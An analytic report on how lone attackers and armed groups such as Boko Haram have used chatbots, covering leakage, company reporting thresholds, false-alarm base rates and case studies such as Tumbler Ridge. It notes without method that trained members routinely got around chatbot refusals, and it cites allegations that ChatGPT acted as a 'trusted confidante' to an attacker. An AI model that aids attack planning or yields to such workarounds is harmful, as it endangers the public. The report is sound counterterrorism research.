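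### Whether AI would replace the people who might talk

Plotters disclose their plans to get practical help, approval or an audience. A chatbot can provide help and approval to some degree. Someone who would once have asked an acquaintance a technical question, or told a friend how angry he was, may now turn to a chatbot instead, and then the acquaintance or friend has nothing to report.

People who post threats to attract attention will probably keep doing so, because a chatbot is a poor substitute for an audience. A chatbot also cannot replace an accomplice whose physical help a plotter needs. AI would therefore probably have the most effect on private disclosures to friends and sympathisers, making them less common. In the American cases, these disclosures contained the most specific information.

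In the data of Strom and colleagues, 18 plots were carried out and 24 came to light through a specific tip or an approach to an informant. Suppose half of those 24 had stayed hidden because the plotter had confided in a chatbot instead. If nothing else had exposed them, 30 plots would have been carried out. The increase would almost certainly have been smaller, because investigators would have discovered some of the plots in other ways and some of the plotters were looking for accomplices.

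However, the conversation leaves a record, and on a commercial service the company can read it. Unlike a friend, the company has the plotter's exact words and no affection for him that might stop it from reporting him. But it sees only the text, while a mother may notice that her son has stopped sleeping or has given away his belongings, and she can tell his usual bad jokes from something new. Open-weight models leave no such record with a company.

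An invented example shows how the two effects could balance. Suppose 60 percent of plotters tell someone close to them, and 30 percent of these confidants go to the police. The police then hear about 18 percent of plotters. If chatbots reduced the share who confide to 40 percent, the police would hear about only 12 percent. To get back to 18 percent, AI companies would have to report about 7 percent of plotters, assuming their reports were independent of those from confidants. If the companies reported 20 percent, the police would hear about roughly 30 percent in total, and plotters would be more likely to be discovered than before.

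Nobody seems to have measured whether leakage to other people has fallen since chatbots became common. The studies behind the leakage figures all cover attackers from before then. Whether AI makes plotters harder or easier to notice may depend more on what companies do with what they can see than on the technology.

### How companies decide whom to report

OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* describes the company's procedure for users who seem to be planning to harm others. Automated systems send their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. At that time, it did not report users who were only at risk of harming themselves, citing their privacy.

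This makes a ban much easier to trigger than a report. Months before an 18-year-old killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI closed her account. It did not report her because its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. She continued to use ChatGPT after the ban.

An "imminent" threat standard is a problem for a company trying to prevent planned attacks. Lone actors often prepare for months, and what they say early on may be serious without being imminent. By the time the threat meets the standard, very little time may remain. But a person's intention is much less certain six months before an attack, and many people who talk about an attack early on will give up.

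OpenAI changed its rules after the attack. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the company told Canadian lawmakers the attacker's banned account would have justified a referral under the new protocols, and that it was improving its detection systems. Security Management reports that OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government also promised to prioritize identifying the highest-risk users. Even if the new rules would have caught this attacker, they may not work well for the next one, and the public would need to know how many people OpenAI reports under them to judge them.

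On 3 December 2026, a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to at least ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI, asking them to do more. Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letters, including all five district attorneys in New York City. They objected that OpenAI's policies do not specifically mention firearms or require the company to tell the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others.

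The prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could make gun violence easier. If a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, the prosecutors want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot cancel. They also want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They want companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

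Requiring two signs together is sensible. Schuurman and colleagues likewise argue that looking for both intent and capability can reduce false alarms. But asking about guns is a weak sign of capability, especially in a country where tens of millions of people own them.

Of the three cases the letters cite, two were suicides and one was an attack on other people. About 27,000 Americans a year kill themselves with guns, so a crisis protocol that worked well would mostly reach people in danger of suicide. That would be a strong reason to adopt one, but it also means that it would often be better to send the report to a crisis team than to the police.

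Companies may soon have less freedom to set their own reporting thresholds. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. If a company could be fined for missing an attacker but not for making a mistaken report, it would have good reason to report almost anyone who raised concern.

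### Why rare events produce false alarms

The chance that a flagged user really is planning an attack depends on how rare such people are, as well as on how good the detector is. If b is the share of all users who are plotters, s is the share of plotters that the system flags, and f is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged users who are plotters is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

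Suppose that a company has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. Its system flags 90 percent of the plotters and only one in 10,000 of the other users, which would be excellent performance. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. They escalate 80 percent of the plotters they see and 1 percent of the other flagged users. All these numbers are invented.

| Stage | Plotters | Other users | Share who are plotters |
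|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | About 500 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the system | 45 | About 50,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 36 | About 500 | 1 in 15 |
| Passed on under a stricter rule | 10 | 20 | 1 in 3 |

A user flagged by the automated system is about 9,000 times as likely to be a plotter as an average user, but more than 99.9 percent of flagged users are not plotters. For half of them to be plotters, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 11 million non-plotters. That accuracy is unlikely when the evidence is a conversation that a novelist or a worried relative might also have.

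Human review helps a great deal, but the police would still receive about 14 mistaken reports for every correct one. The stricter rule in the last row, which might require an explicit and imminent plan, reduces this to two but misses 40 of the 50 plotters. A strict threshold, like the one OpenAI used before 2026, produces fewer false alarms but misses more attackers than a looser one.

Profiles of typical attackers are little help in identifying future ones, because attackers are so rare. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public. The terrorists were significantly more likely, for example, to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder or no job. But if a trait is four times as common among attackers as among everyone else, it only raises the chance that a person with it is an attacker from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 2.5 million. Specific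 statements about a plan are far more informative than any such trait.

Whether 14 mistaken reports are too many depends on how the authorities respond. A phone call from a trained person does little harm, and some of the people who are not plotters may need help for other reasons. But if armed officers come to the house, one mistake could be fatal. Mistaken reports also add to the total workload. The Canary reports that Prevent is on course to receive more than 10,000 referrals in 2026, a third more than in 2024, and that a senior police officer has described the programme as overwhelmed. More reports could make a failure like the one in Southport more likely if they leave less time for each.

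The privacy objection would remain even if the detector made few mistakes. The company must scan the conversations of 500 million people to find the 50 plotters, and many of those people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor. Its reviewers would read the private conversations of tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Repressive governments could also use such a system to find dissidents.

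Monitoring might even reduce the number of warnings. Someone who fears a visit from the police may not mention his violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have urged him to get help. Strom and colleagues warned of a similar risk in ordinary policing. The public and informants exposed about 40 percent of the foiled plots in their study, and they advised police to avoid profiling people by race or religion because police would lose the trust on which such tips depend.

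## Lone attackers who used chatbots

Since the start of 2025, police in several countries have reported that attackers used chatbots while preparing. Several research groups now keep lists of such cases, and the totals depend on what each group includes.

### How many cases there are

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* in 2026. The paper covers violent plots in Europe and North America and leaves out AI used only for propaganda. The geographical limit excludes, for example, the cell blamed for the 2025 bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi. The paper reports "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025 but analyses twelve, so "about a dozen" is a fair reading.

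Tech Against Terrorism has a longer list, partly because it includes mass violence of any kind. By July 2026 the organisation had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant". It linked these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a database of that year's plots and attacks, in which plotters used AI to learn, to refine their tactics in conversation and to make pictures of what they had in mind. Some of these uses may matter much more than others. DW mentions a man suspected of starting the 2025 Palisades fire in California, who had used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities. Such images don't help anyone start a fire, though they may reveal something about a person's state of mind.

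A death is therefore "linked to" AI if the attacker had used AI, whether or not it made any difference. According to Broekaert and Clarke, the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had used smart glasses to scout the area. By the same standard, the 14 deaths he caused would all be "linked to" smart glasses.

The Czech news site Novinky.cz reported Tech Against Terrorism's figure under a headline that translates as "AI helped plan attacks. More than 70 deaths confirmed" (*S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI*), although the article says only that the organisation connects the deaths with these cases. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, warn of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Reporting a total as "confirmed" when the deaths are only "linked" could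 start such a cascade.

ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots. Europol reports 45 attacks in the EU that year, including failed and foiled ones, which brings the total to 119. Even if all twelve of ICCT's plots had taken place in the US or EU in 2025, AI would have featured in only about one in ten of these cases. The comparison is rough, because ISD includes some violence that ICCT might not.

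One in ten is a low share for such a common product. If a third of people like the plotters used chatbots, and the plotters did so at the same rate, about 40 of the 119 would have had some history of AI use, even if it had helped none of them. The lists therefore probably miss many cases, and DW notes that security agencies often do not release the details. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, expected AI to appear in more investigations simply because more people were using it in place of search engines.

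Deaths per case can mislead in the other direction. Tech Against Terrorism's totals come to a little over two deaths per case, while ISD's 50 deaths in 74 attacks and plots come to about 0.7. The difference could come from how cases are found rather than from AI. Investigators and journalists look harder at an attacker's accounts after a massacre than after a minor attack, so the deadliest cases are the most likely to end up on a list of AI cases.

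### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old American soldier, shot himself in a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries, and the hotel was almost undamaged.

The insurance news site Carrier Management reports that police concluded from his ChatGPT searches that he had used AI to help plan the attack. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this a "game-changer" and said he knew of no earlier American case in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Both statements can be true, because a chatbot can save a person time even when it gives him only public information.

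Livelsberger used AI for instructions, but he probably did not lack them. He was a decorated member of the US Army's Special Forces who had served twice in Afghanistan. He had no criminal record, and neither the local police nor the FBI was watching him. According to his writings, he did not intend to kill anyone else. If that is true, the low number of injuries does not mean the attack failed, and the case provides little evidence about whether AI can make an attacker more dangerous.

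On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Varga includes him among attackers who used a chatbot mainly for technical information, in his case about explosives. Federal investigators described this use in a criminal complaint against Daniel Park. They accused Park of supplying Bartkus with materials and of staying at Bartkus's home for about two weeks, where the two allegedly experimented together. Park died in custody that June, before the accusations went to trial.

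If these claims were true, Bartkus was not strictly a lone actor, because another person had given him access to the means and a chance to practise, neither of which a chatbot can supply. As in the Las Vegas case, he used AI for instructions. These may have mattered more to Bartkus because he had no military training, but it is unclear how much he had already learned elsewhere.

### Pirkkala

Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old stabbed three fellow pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. Varga reports that the attacker used ChatGPT over six months of preparation. DW and Wells both report that he also used it to write a manifesto.

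The boy already had a knife, and as a pupil he could walk into the school. An attack like this needs hardly any instructions, so if AI made a difference, it was probably by helping him persist. Writing a manifesto makes a person set out his reasons, and help with the writing might have kept him committed to the plan. Alternatively, he may have used ChatGPT much as other pupils use it for essays, with no effect on his intentions.

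He prepared for six months, which is between the average planning times that Lindekilde and colleagues found for impulsive attackers and for those with firm ties to a movement. None of the attackers they studied had today's chatbots, so the length of his preparation does not settle the matter.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school.

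OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and decided not to alert the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI does not dispute the ban or the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town, and the company has since changed its rules for referring cases to the police.

Much of what people say about the case goes beyond these facts. The lawsuits against OpenAI that Varga summarises allege that several employees recommended contacting the Canadian police and that the company's leaders chose only to close the account. They also claim that ChatGPT used its memory feature to build a detailed picture of Van Rootselaar's grievances over several months, and that it responded with what looked like human empathy. One complaint calls the chatbot a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally". These are allegations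 until a court has tested them or OpenAI has accepted them.

In September 2026, the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were parts of the conversations, including tactical advice. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reports that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. When journalists asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police whether its officers had seen the conversations, a spokesman said only that every company asked for information had complied. The police may well have the full record, but they have not confirmed that the published extracts are genuine.

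The report still led British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, to write to the federal government the next day, asking for changes to the Criminal Code that would make it easier to hold AI companies accountable. The province is also suing OpenAI and Altman, as are survivors and witnesses.

If the allegations are true, the attacker's AI use was relevant to both persistence and instructions. It is clearer that she already had guns and knew the school, which she had once attended. After the attack, the police said they had been to her home several times because of concerns about her mental health. On one visit they had removed guns, which they later returned to their lawful owner.

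The case also involves opportunity. Contrary to the usual fear about AI, Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT made her easier to notice, because it gave OpenAI something to flag. But OpenAI knew what she had written, the police knew about her mental health and the guns, and neither had all of this information. Knowledge of the Southport attacker's history was similarly divided among several organisations.

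### Montreal

The Montreal case is the least certain of the five. RCMP's *Minor arrested on terrorism allegations* (2026) reports that officers arrested a young man on 21 August, after an investigation that began a few weeks earlier with intelligence from the FBI. The police allege that he was planning an attack at a school and had used AI in the "potential planning". They also accuse him of posting threatening messages. *FBI lead RCMP to arrest minor allegedly planning school attack using AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the messages appeared on the messaging service Telegram.

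Prosecutors had not charged him when Rowe's article appeared. The OECD's *Montreal Minor Arrested for Allegedly Using AI to Plan School Attack* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, adds that he had to obey strict conditions during the investigation. The RCMP said it had reasonable grounds to fear that he might commit a crime. A Canadian court can restrict a person's freedom on such grounds without convicting them.

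Nobody was hurt. It is unclear what the suspect had already obtained, how he used AI, or whether he would have carried out an attack. Threats on Telegram are an ordinary form of leakage, so they could have exposed him even if he had never used a chatbot.

### The five cases by limit

| Case | Instructions | Persistence | Opportunity | Others killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Police and OpenAI confirm AI use | No sign of an effect | No sign of an effect | 0 |
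| Palm Springs | Investigators describe AI use | No sign of an effect | Human helper allegedly supplied materials | 0 |
| Pirkkala | Reported, but little needed | Possible | Already had access | 0 |
| Tumbler Ridge | Alleged | Alleged | AI use alerted OpenAI, which did not tell police | 8 |
| Montreal | Alleged | Unknown | Police intervened first | 0 |

The table has no column for practical skill because nobody has publicly shown that a chatbot made any of these people better at hands-on work. The closest evidence is McMahill's remark about building a device, but Livelsberger could have followed advice without becoming more skilled, and he already had years of military training.

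Instructions appear in every row of the table, partly because investigators can easily recognise a question about an attack in a chat log. Encouragement is harder to identify because it is spread over many messages and its effect on a person leaves no separate trace, so the table may understate how often AI affected persistence. This difficulty may also explain why GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists a growing number of confirmed cases in which extremists talked to AI while planning an attack, but treats Chail's radicalisation as seemingly unique.

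Varga instead argues that counterterrorism agencies could have detected the AI use in almost none of these cases, because it took place in private conversations. He is probably right, but agencies also could not have detected much of what earlier plotters did, such as reading a manual at home.

### Whether the attacks would have happened anyway

We would have to know what the same person would have done without AI to know what it contributed. He might not have attacked at all, or he might have attacked later or done less harm. We cannot work this out from a chat log alone, because it shows what he asked and was told, but not what he already knew, where else he would have looked, or whether he acted on the answer.

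Most specialists doubt that AI has made a large difference so far. Wells found in September 2025 that none of the public cases appeared to involve abilities that would have been hard to get without AI. He considered Las Vegas, Pirkkala and a case in New York, in which a man arrested for throwing a homemade device onto subway tracks said he had used AI to help make it. Glazzard and colleagues also see gains in efficiency but no new capabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), Subrahmanian expects AI to lower the barriers to terrorism gradually.

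These judgements rest on little evidence. Wells wrote before Tumbler Ridge and before the release of much stronger models. Glazzard and colleagues mention a review that found 28 studies of AI and terrorism. Only one of them discussed how easier access to information might benefit terrorists, and only in passing. Because researchers have hardly studied this question, a lack of evidence is a weak basis for answering it.

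Some attackers might not have found the same information without a chatbot, even if it was available online. OpenAI was probably right that Livelsberger could have found his online, and as a Special Forces soldier he very likely would have. A 16-year-old with the same search engine might have failed or given up. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. But she thinks it can shorten the path to violence even before any planning begins, by confirming grievances a person already has. That effect doesn't depend on whether the information was available online.

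Measurements of uplift could help in principle. If people with AI are U times as likely to succeed as similar people without it, and AI never turns a success into a failure, then the share of successes among AI users that would not have happened without it is

(U − 1) / U

In the Active Site trial, the combined estimate of U for a typical laboratory task was 1.42, which implies that about 30 percent of successes with AI would not have happened without it. Nobody has measured U for attacks. If it were 1.2, about one in six successful attacks by people who used AI would not have succeeded without it, but nobody could identify which ones.

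The formula also shows why individual cases are hard to settle. AI is more likely than not to have been decisive in a typical success only if U is above 2. Below that, the best guess about any one attacker is that he would have succeeded without AI, even though AI caused some of the attacks. AI could therefore have caused attacks even if we cannot point to a single one that it caused.

Like the older records, the lists leave out people who gave up. If some of them gave up because a chatbot refused to help or urged them to talk to a friend, leaving them out makes AI look worse. Even a complete list of attackers who used AI could not show whether AI had led to more attacks than it had prevented.

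The Las Vegas explosion would probably have happened without AI, perhaps a little later. The Palm Springs bombing might also have happened without it if Park really did supply materials and practise with Bartkus, although better instructions could have affected how much damage the bomb did. In Pirkkala, AI contributed nothing to the boy's means or access, but it is unclear whether he would have kept going for six months without it, and only he could say much about that. The Montreal case involved no attack.

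Tumbler Ridge is the hardest case, and the answer matters most there. More evidence may also come out in this case, because the lawsuits could bring the full conversations before a court. If the messages are dated, they would show whether Van Rootselaar wrote about killing people from the start or only after months of use. A similar chronology allowed the judge in Chail's case to find that he had formed his plan before he began using the chatbot.

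In a negligence case, courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for something the defendant did or failed to do. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, without proving that ChatGPT made her any more likely to attack. It is also uncertain whether a call would have prevented it. The police would have had eight months to act and some reason to take a warning seriously, but they had already removed guns from the home once and given them back.

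## Cells and organised groups that used chatbots

Organised armed groups have also begun to ask chatbots for help. Unlike a lone attacker, a group can divide the work, practise on ground it controls, pay for equipment and replace the people it loses. The best evidence of what a group can do with AI comes from Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency based in north-east Nigeria. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS). According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the conflict has killed about 43,000 people.

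### What former members described

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at Cambridge, published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a field study of how Boko Haram uses chatbots. Earlier research had relied mostly on what extremists post online, which is largely propaganda. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They told her that both Boko Haram factions consulted ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other chatbots for help with weapons and explosives before attacks, for tactical advice during them, and to find out what had gone wrong afterwards.

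Both factions had set up special units of five to 20 people for this work. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who asked a chatbot and sent back the answer. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* adds that the units drew on trusted bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. These specialists could probably spot some of the errors in a chatbot's answers that would mislead a novice.

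Foreign jihadists, including operatives linked to Islamic State, taught Boko Haram members to use chatbots. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes dozens of members watching demonstrations on a big screen. The trainers also supplied laptops and kept helping afterwards. Chatbots sometimes refused requests, but former members said that people with enough training could usually get around the refusals.

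News outlets disagree about when Juelich did the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, and France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) dates the last one to mid-2025. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026, which fits Chow's statement that the interviews took place over the year before publication. The earliest dates probably confuse the interviews with the events described in them. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which draws on an interview with Juelich, reports that the accounts cover AI use in 2023 and 2024, and that one person could describe 2025.

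The period of use matters more than the date of the interviews. Nearly everything in the study concerns models that are now about two years old and the safeguards they had then. Companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since, and the models have also become much more capable, so the study is a poor guide to what a trained group could get from a chatbot now.

### Eighteen deaths in training

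A group can still have much work to do after a chatbot has advised it, as in an episode that AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) summarises from Juelich's report. Trenches around a Nigerian military base had stopped an attack by ISWAP fighters on motorcycles. The fighters' commanders consulted a chatbot about jumping the trenches, an idea that one former member said came from a film. Eighteen fighters died while practising the jump, and eight mastered it.

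If those 26 were the only people who tried, a learner had about a 31 percent chance of success and a 69 percent chance of dying. A group that sent ten people to train at those odds could expect about three successes and a 97 percent chance of at least one. A lone actor gets only one try if failure kills him, so his chance of success stays at about 31 percent, the same as that of each member of the group.

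A lone attacker might not face the same odds. He might practise more cautiously than a fighter under orders, or decide that the plan was not worth his life. Most of the fighters known to have tried died despite having the advice, although another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." We can't tell whether the advice reduced the number of deaths, because nobody knows how many fighters would have died without it.

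The next attack reportedly did cross the trenches. The database tentatively identifies it as an assault on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024. A Nigerian news report from the time doesn't mention AI, and its headline calls the battle a decisive defeat for Boko Haram. If this was the same attack, ISWAP lost the battle even though it had crossed the trenches it had asked about.

### How far to trust the interviews

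The former members' claims are worth taking seriously. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and had built trust with people who rarely talk to outsiders. Members of rival factions, who were trained through different contacts, gave similar accounts. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research.

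These accounts are better evidence that the groups used AI than that AI helped them. Twenty-seven people are a small sample of a large insurgency, and several may have been describing the same events. Some may have wanted to please a researcher who was interested in AI, or to blame a machine for what they had done. People also tend to remember advice that came before a success and forget advice that led nowhere.

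One former fighter recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died. He said AI helped the group learn that smaller units were sometimes better. But a group that asks for advice after its worst defeats will usually do better next time, whatever the advice, because the next battle is unlikely to go as badly. An experienced commander might also have suggested smaller units, since their benefits are well known.

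While the group was using chatbots, it also had foreign trainers in its camps, was adapting drones for combat and was learning to use captured weapons. Former members say that their explosives became more powerful after they consulted AI, but the trainers may be responsible for some of that improvement. There is no similar faction that had the same trainers but no chatbots, so the two effects can't be separated.

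Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and HSToday notes that she does not claim it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, her report says that improvements in recruitment, intelligence and communication can together enable complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This is consistent with HSToday's reading, because a group could need several improvements at once without needing AI to achieve them. The passage also fits the idea that modest gains at each stage of an attack multiply. A group is well placed to make such gains because it can assign different people to each stage.

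The baseline for judging what chatbots added for Boko Haram should include the veteran commanders and foreign advisers it already had, as well as the internet. Juelich told AFP that chatbots were new in that they gave step-by-step instructions and answered specific questions, but a human expert can do both. A lone actor seldom has such an expert, so the same answer might add more to his knowledge than to the group's, even though the group can do much more with it.

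### The Red Fort cell

On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi. Published death tolls range from about 10 to 15, partly because some of the injured died in hospital over the following days. Indian investigators blame a cell whose alleged members included several doctors. The cell falls between a lone actor and an insurgency.

Prosecutors allege that the cell used AI in its preparations. If so, AI was one source of help among several. According to investigators, the members had scientific educations, divided the work and were in touch with militants abroad. Even if prosecutors prove that the cell used a chatbot, it will be hard to tell how much the chatbot added to what the members could have learned from each other.

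Having several members also made the cell easier to find. Police investigating militant posters in Kashmir had traced and arrested several alleged members before the explosion, but the man who drove the car was still free. Police could not have found a lone attacker through arrested associates, but nobody would have been left to carry on after his own arrest.

### Efficiency or new capability

Two months before Juelich's study appeared, Glazzard and colleagues argued that AI makes terrorists more efficient but gives them little new capability. They examined what chatbots let terrorists do, how easily terrorists can get and use them, and what the results are. They found that chatbots speed up propaganda and research on targets, but saw little evidence that chatbots' answers lead to new methods of attack.

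Glazzard and colleagues also argue that terrorists have adopted new means of communication quickly, from newspapers to social media, but usually carry out attacks with things that are cheap, reliable and close at hand. In the 2000s, political leaders warned that terrorists might use weapons of mass destruction or launch devastating cyberattacks, but many of the attacks that followed involved knives and vehicles. Glazzard and colleagues worry that attention to imagined catastrophes takes money and effort away from countering more likely threats.

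Glazzard and colleagues cited an unpublished observation by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer that jihadists did not seem to be using generative AI, which he attributed to a lack of operational need. Juelich's interviews weaken this view, because former members of Boko Haram described using AI frequently and having many needs for it. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke had cautioned against assuming that extremists adopt technology swiftly and skilfully. Boko Haram does seem to have adopted chatbots swiftly, but the training deaths leave some doubt about how skilfully it used them.

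Two of their other reasons for expecting slow adoption also look weaker. They pointed out that few people have internet access in some countries with serious terrorist threats, citing a figure of 13 percent for Chad, where Boko Haram also operates. But one unit with a few connected laptops can serve a whole faction, so national figures are a poor guide to an organised group's access. They also thought that jihadists, who prize religious authority, would be reluctant to rely on algorithms. Juelich took her title, "God has helped us, and so will AI", from a commander who evidently saw no conflict. However, their concern was mainly about propaganda, and asking a chatbot about a captured gun is very different from asking it for a religious ruling.

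Their central claim still holds, because the violence the former members described was conventional and they mostly used AI to do familiar things better. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that some of them said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but considering them is far short of having them. Boko Haram's choice of technology also fits the historical pattern, since commercial chatbots are cheap, easy to use and available almost everywhere.

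Glazzard and colleagues also discuss "false affordance", where a tool seems useful for something but is not. This is another reason for caution about Juelich's interviews, because the former members' enthusiasm shows that they believed AI was useful, but they may have been wrong.

The distinction between efficiency and capability is less helpful for people acting alone. A technique that armed groups have known for decades would still be a new capability for a 19-year-old who could not manage it last month. Saving time also matters more to him, because he might otherwise have given up, while a group would only have taken longer. Glazzard and colleagues could therefore be right about terrorism as a whole and still underestimate the effect on some individuals. Juelich interviewed only people who had belonged to an organisation, so her study can't settle this.

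### What a lone attacker still lacks

| | Boko Haram's factions | Lone actor |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot | Special units with outside trainers | Himself, usually untrained |
| Judging the answers | Engineers and weapons specialists | Himself, often a novice |
| Practice | Camps and many fighters | Little space, and a risk that someone notices |
| Serious accidents | The group carries on | The plot probably ends |
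| Staying unnoticed | Less important where the group controls territory | Essential until the attack |

A chatbot narrows the gap most in the first row, because it costs little or nothing and a lone user can ask it questions without a commander's permission. It may narrow the second row somewhat if its answers become reliable enough that a novice rarely has to check them. It does very little about practice and nothing about the consequences of an accident. A group and a lone actor therefore differ less in their access to advice than in what they can do with it.

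Boko Haram overcame chatbots' refusals with training, outside support and people whose job was to keep trying. A safeguard that failed against such a group might still stop many lone users, especially hesitant ones. But a lone user can switch to a different chatbot as easily as a group can, and Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one company do not make society safer if others don't care about safety.

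Acting alone has some advantages for an attacker. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that groups with close ties to local people have a reason to avoid indiscriminate or catastrophic violence, because they depend on those people for recruits, resources and legitimacy. A lone actor has no such support to lose. Secrecy is another advantage. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, treats AI's effect on detection as a danger separate from any gain in skill. That effect matters more for a lone actor than for an insurgency whose enemies already know it exists.

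Groups may also pass on what they learn. Juelich thinks that knowledge of how to use AI spreads along the same routes as knowledge of weapons and tactics, and that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates. An organisation could also teach a sympathiser abroad, as virtual planners did before chatbots. He would then no longer strictly be a lone actor, but he would still lack the group's camps and spare fighters.

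Researchers learned about Boko Haram's AI use from people who had left the group and were willing to talk. A lone actor has no former comrades to interview, so most of the evidence about him will be in AI companies' records. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that information about terrorists' use of AI is scattered among companies, intelligence agencies and researchers. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share it. For attackers acting alone, the centre's value would depend heavily on what the companies contributed.
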